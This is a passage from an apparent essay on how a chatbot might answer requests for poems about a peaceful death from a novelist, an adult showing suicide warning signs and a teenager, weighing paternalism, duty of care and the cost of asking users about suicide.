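A chatbot that declines to write a poem doesn't stop anyone from writing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on suicide distinguishes a right to others' noninterference from a right to their assistance. By the same distinction, an adult has a right to write a poem about death without interference, but it doesn't follow that he has a right to a co-author. The chatbot's refusal resembles what Mill called avoidance. This argument weakens as more people do all their writing with software from a few companies. If all of those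 companies refused the same subject, the effect on their customers would be close to that of a ban.

Mill also thought that if people are free to do something, others should usually be free to advise them to do it. He was less sure when the adviser profits, and after setting out the arguments on both sides, he declined to decide whether punishing the adviser is justified. A chatbot company has nothing to gain from the adult's death, but it may earn money from his twentieth draft whether or not the poem is good for him.

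### Choices that may not be voluntary

Soft paternalism allows interference with a person for his own good only when he may not be choosing freely or with full knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* contrasts it with hard paternalism, which sometimes also allows interference with a fully voluntary choice. Mill's example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain and he knows about it, others may only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents him from thinking clearly. A user who has spent half the night drafting his own farewell could be in such a state.

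Feinberg argued that the larger and more irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before others have to respect it. Suicidal wishes often fail a high standard of voluntariness, because they can pass quickly and many suicidal people are ambivalent and hope somebody will step in. Most of us know we could become depressed, and we might agree now to a short interruption if we did.

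Suicidal people can also struggle to grasp that death is final, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and may imagine that they will still have experiences afterwards. The homecoming poem depends on the same idea, since its speaker arrives somewhere and enjoys being there. But a religious user may sincerely believe in such a place, so the belief alone doesn't show that his judgement is impaired.

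The philosopher Michael Cholbi disputes the practical case for paternalism in *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (Blog of the APA, 2025). He argues that preventing a suicide against someone's will is justified only if the person is likely to attempt it, the measure works better than one they would accept, and it makes their life better overall. Forced treatment often fails at least one of these tests. People kept in hospital, for example, can lose their jobs and friends.

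A question in a chat passes these tests much more easily. It takes the adult a few seconds, and he can ignore it. Cholbi himself recommends measures that people consent to. His argument is a stronger objection to sending the police to a man's home because of a poem and a few hints than to asking him a question.

Soft paternalism is harder to apply to an adult who answers calmly that he has thought about his death for years and still wants the poem. Feinberg would not interfere with a sufficiently voluntary choice. Arneson thinks it is fanatical never to interfere when the interference is slight and the good at stake is enormous. A company doesn't have to settle this dispute, because even on Feinberg's view the adult's freedom to choose doesn't oblige anyone to write for him.

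### A duty of care

Clinicians would start from what the user has already told the chatbot. A doctor couldn't ignore that a patient had stopped sleeping, given away his belongings and called himself a burden just because the patient had come about something else. The company behind the chatbot knows that many of its users are in crisis, and its software can store what they write.

According to Teismann and colleagues, the law typically expects clinicians to assess a patient carefully and to act reasonably on what they could have known at the time. This duty doesn't require an accurate forecast. They also describe a precautionary principle, under which a plausible threat to life justifies action even when nobody can quantify it. Doctors follow the same principle when they see a patient with chest pain.

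The adult never agreed to be a patient, though, and the chatbot can't examine him or arrange to see him again. There is also no single clinical standard for it to follow. When OpenAI had clinicians judge replies about mental health, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

Clinicians are also moving away from dividing patients into risky and safe. NICE tells them not to use low, medium and high risk categories to decide who is offered treatment. *Pokorny's complaint* (2017) cites a 1983 study in which more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. Nielssen, Wallace and Large, who wrote the paper, propose that mental health services instead try to give every patient an adequate standard of care, as a universal precaution.

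A chatbot could apply this idea to the 80 people in the invented example who are at risk but show no sign of it. It can't identify them, so any reply to a request for the poem should make it easy for the user to add that the poem is about himself. This may make little difference to everyone else. When OpenAI internally tested ChatGPT's safety summaries, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. A novelist writing about death might notice more of a difference than users did in everyday chats.

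### What to look for in the text

The request and the drafts also contain evidence about the user.

| Feature | Why it matters | Who else might want it |
|---|---|---|
| The user is the main character | He may be imagining his own death in detail | A poet or memoirist |
| Real people are named | He may be working out how they would react, or writing to them | Someone in mourning |
| The piece would work as a goodbye | Finishing it may be part of preparing to die | A novelist, or a patient with a terminal illness |
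| Death is the only way out | The story leaves no room for anything else to help | Anyone writing a tragedy |
| Each draft removes a reason to stay | The user may be arguing himself out of his doubts | An editor who dislikes sentimental lines |

A goodbye in the piece should count most. It makes it more likely that the user is in danger, and if he is, it makes the piece more harmful because he can leave it for someone. A plot in which death is the only way out is much weaker evidence of danger, since many good plays have such a plot, but it may make the piece worse for him to reread.

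The risk of using real people's names in suicide fiction is easy to underrate. In the story that Axios reported, Claude predicted how a real person, Transluce's chief scientist, might react. A story can explore what a death does to a family through an invented sister's grief, but a prediction about a user's real sister can persuade the user that she would cope.

Several features together can change the probability quickly. In the invented example, the odds that a user is at acute risk start at 1 to 49. The warning sign is twenty times as common among people at risk, so it raises the odds to 20 to 49, the 29% from before. If people at risk are also three times as likely to want a real relative named in the poem, and the adult asks to include his sister's name, the odds become 60 to 49, or about 55%. This overstates the risk if the same people tend to show both signs, which they probably do.

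### A reply to the novelist

The novelist's request is one sentence in a new chat. In the table, asking her first scores 0.1 higher than writing the poem right away, but that difference is smaller than the likely error in any of the guesses it is based on. She would also reasonably find it odd to have to explain herself before getting a poem that could be read at a funeral.

The chatbot can avoid the choice by writing the poem straight away, on the most ordinary reading of the request, and asking about the speaker underneath it. Most people who want a poem about a gentle death probably have old age or illness in mind. After the poem, it could add:

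> I imagined her at the end of a long life, since you didn't say. Is she a character in something you're writing or someone you know, or is this about you?

If the novelist answers that the speaker is a character who kills herself in chapter nine and has no doubts about it, the chatbot should write the poem without including a method or softening what the character believes. It could also ask what the other characters think of the poem when they find it, as a good editor would.

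Her answer could be untrue, and the chatbot can't check it. But nothing else in the conversation suggests danger, and a chatbot that refused everyone who might be lying would turn away nearly all honest users. If she later asks it to put her own street and her sister's name in the poem, the chatbot has new evidence and should ask again.

If someone at risk sends the same sentence, he gets a poem about an old woman's death, which is probably less harmful to him than one about a suicide. He also gets a question he can answer honestly if he wants.

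### A reply to the adult

With two weeks of messages available, the chatbot should briefly decline the homecoming and ask the adult directly about suicide. It could write:

> I'm not going to write this one tonight, whatever you tell me next, because you've written lately that you can't sleep, you've been giving your things away, and you feel like a burden on your family. Are you thinking about killing yourself?

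The words "whatever you tell me next" take away his reason to lie. In the calculation, a denial isn't enough to change the decision, so the chatbot can truthfully tell him that the decision doesn't depend on it.

If he says yes, the chatbot should leave the poem for later and ask whether he is in immediate danger, give him the number of a crisis line or the emergency services, and ask who could be with him tonight. It could offer to help him write two lines to his sister asking her to come over. If he doesn't want to call anyone, it should ask what is putting him off. It shouldn't promise to always be there, because it can't keep that promise.

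If he says no, the chatbot might answer:

> Thanks for telling me. I'd still like to know how things got this hard. When did you stop sleeping?

Some clinicians begin in a similar way, with a narrative interview that invites a patient to explain how a crisis came about. It usually takes about ten minutes. Teismann and colleagues cite an initial study in which suicidal thoughts fell more after the interview than after a standard risk assessment. Those patients were talking to a clinician, and a chatbot may not have the same effect.

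If he still wants a poem, the chatbot can offer one about how tired he is, in which a man sits in his kitchen at four in the morning because the dog has woken up too. The poem would stay close to what he has written about his nights, and it wouldn't have to end with anyone dying or feeling better.

If the software hasn't kept his earlier messages, he gets the same reply as the novelist. The chatbot's only chance to learn about the rest is then the question it asks below the poem.

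### A reply to the teenager

A larger share of teenagers may be at risk. Campbell et al. (2025) cite a national survey in which more than 19% of American high school students said they had considered attempting suicide. Far fewer would be at acute risk on any one evening. If 5% of the teenagers who ask for this poem were at acute risk, again an invented number, the share among those who showed no warning signs would be about 2%.

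That is about the same as the novelist's probability, but the chatbot has more reason to ask before it writes. Mill reversed his presumption for children, so those who want to leave a child's choice alone have to justify doing so. A wrong guess may also do more harm at fifteen than at forty, and a student with an assignment can answer the question in one word. The chatbot could reply:

> I can help with a poem about someone dying peacefully. Who is the speaker? Is this for school, or about something in your own life? Either is fine.

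If the request is for homework on Emily Dickinson, the chatbot can write about a very old speaker and explain how Dickinson made Death so polite. If a friend has died by suicide, it can help the teenager write as the person who misses her, and ask how the teenager has been since. It shouldn't write the homecoming in the friend's voice, because a grieving teenager might take it as an invitation.

If the teenager says the poem's speaker is them, the chatbot should ask directly about suicide and then help them tell an adult. Common Sense Media (2025) argues that chatbots should quickly hand teenagers in mental health conversations over to human care, and criticizes them for ending replies with questions that keep the conversation going. The chatbot should do more than give a phone number. Many teenagers won't know how to begin, so it could help them word the first sentence to a parent, or to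 an aunt or school counsellor if home is part of the problem. It should stay in the conversation until someone is with them, and ask who is nearby rather than about the poem.

### Changing the ending

Critics could object that a chatbot which steers a poem towards hope is giving therapy to an adult who asked for literature, and they would be right if it did so secretly. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, an interference can be paternalistic even if the person is unaware of it. The company could not defend a secret change as a nudge either. A nudge makes one option easier to choose but leaves the others available, whereas the adult would receive a different poem and believe it was the one he had requested.

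The objection mostly disappears if the chatbot openly suggests another ending to the writer. This is ordinary persuasion, which needs little justification because he still makes the decision.

Other critics will complain that hopeful endings make bad poems. In the novelist's case, this complaint is reason enough for the chatbot to leave her ending alone. Her scene depends on a character who has no doubts, and a timely interruption, such as a barking dog, would ruin it.

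The adult might find a hopeful last verse just as false, and the trials of recovery stories found only small benefits. But the poem could end with neither a homecoming nor a recovery. For example, the speaker could sit down on the front step with her coat on because the dog has fallen asleep across her feet. Nobody has tested whether such an ending would help him, but it is no more sentimental than the one he requested, in which everything turns out well.

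### When a question drives people away

Some users will leave when a chatbot asks whether they are suicidal. They may be embarrassed, fear that somebody will call the police, or just want a poem. Studies in which researchers asked people about suicide provide limited reassurance, because the participants had agreed to take part.

de Rooij and colleagues allow for this kind of problem in medicine. A test that is costly or harmful may not be worth doing even when the probability is between the two thresholds. For the chatbot, we can estimate how many people would have to leave before asking became a mistake. Suppose that everyone at risk who leaves gets the poem from another chatbot and suffers the full harm of 20, while those who stay suffer 5. With R at 15, asking the adult would still be better than refusing him unless about four in five people like him left. It would be better than writing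 the poem unless nearly all of them did.

The result is much closer for the novelist. If the question burdens her by more than about 0.3, roughly a third of the burden of a refusal, the chatbot does better to write first. Putting the question below the poem therefore suits her.

The wording probably matters too. "Are you safe?" invites a quick yes from someone who wants to get on with the poem, and a paragraph about the company's policies would make almost anyone end the conversation. The question to the adult repeats three things he wrote, so he can at least see why the chatbot is asking.
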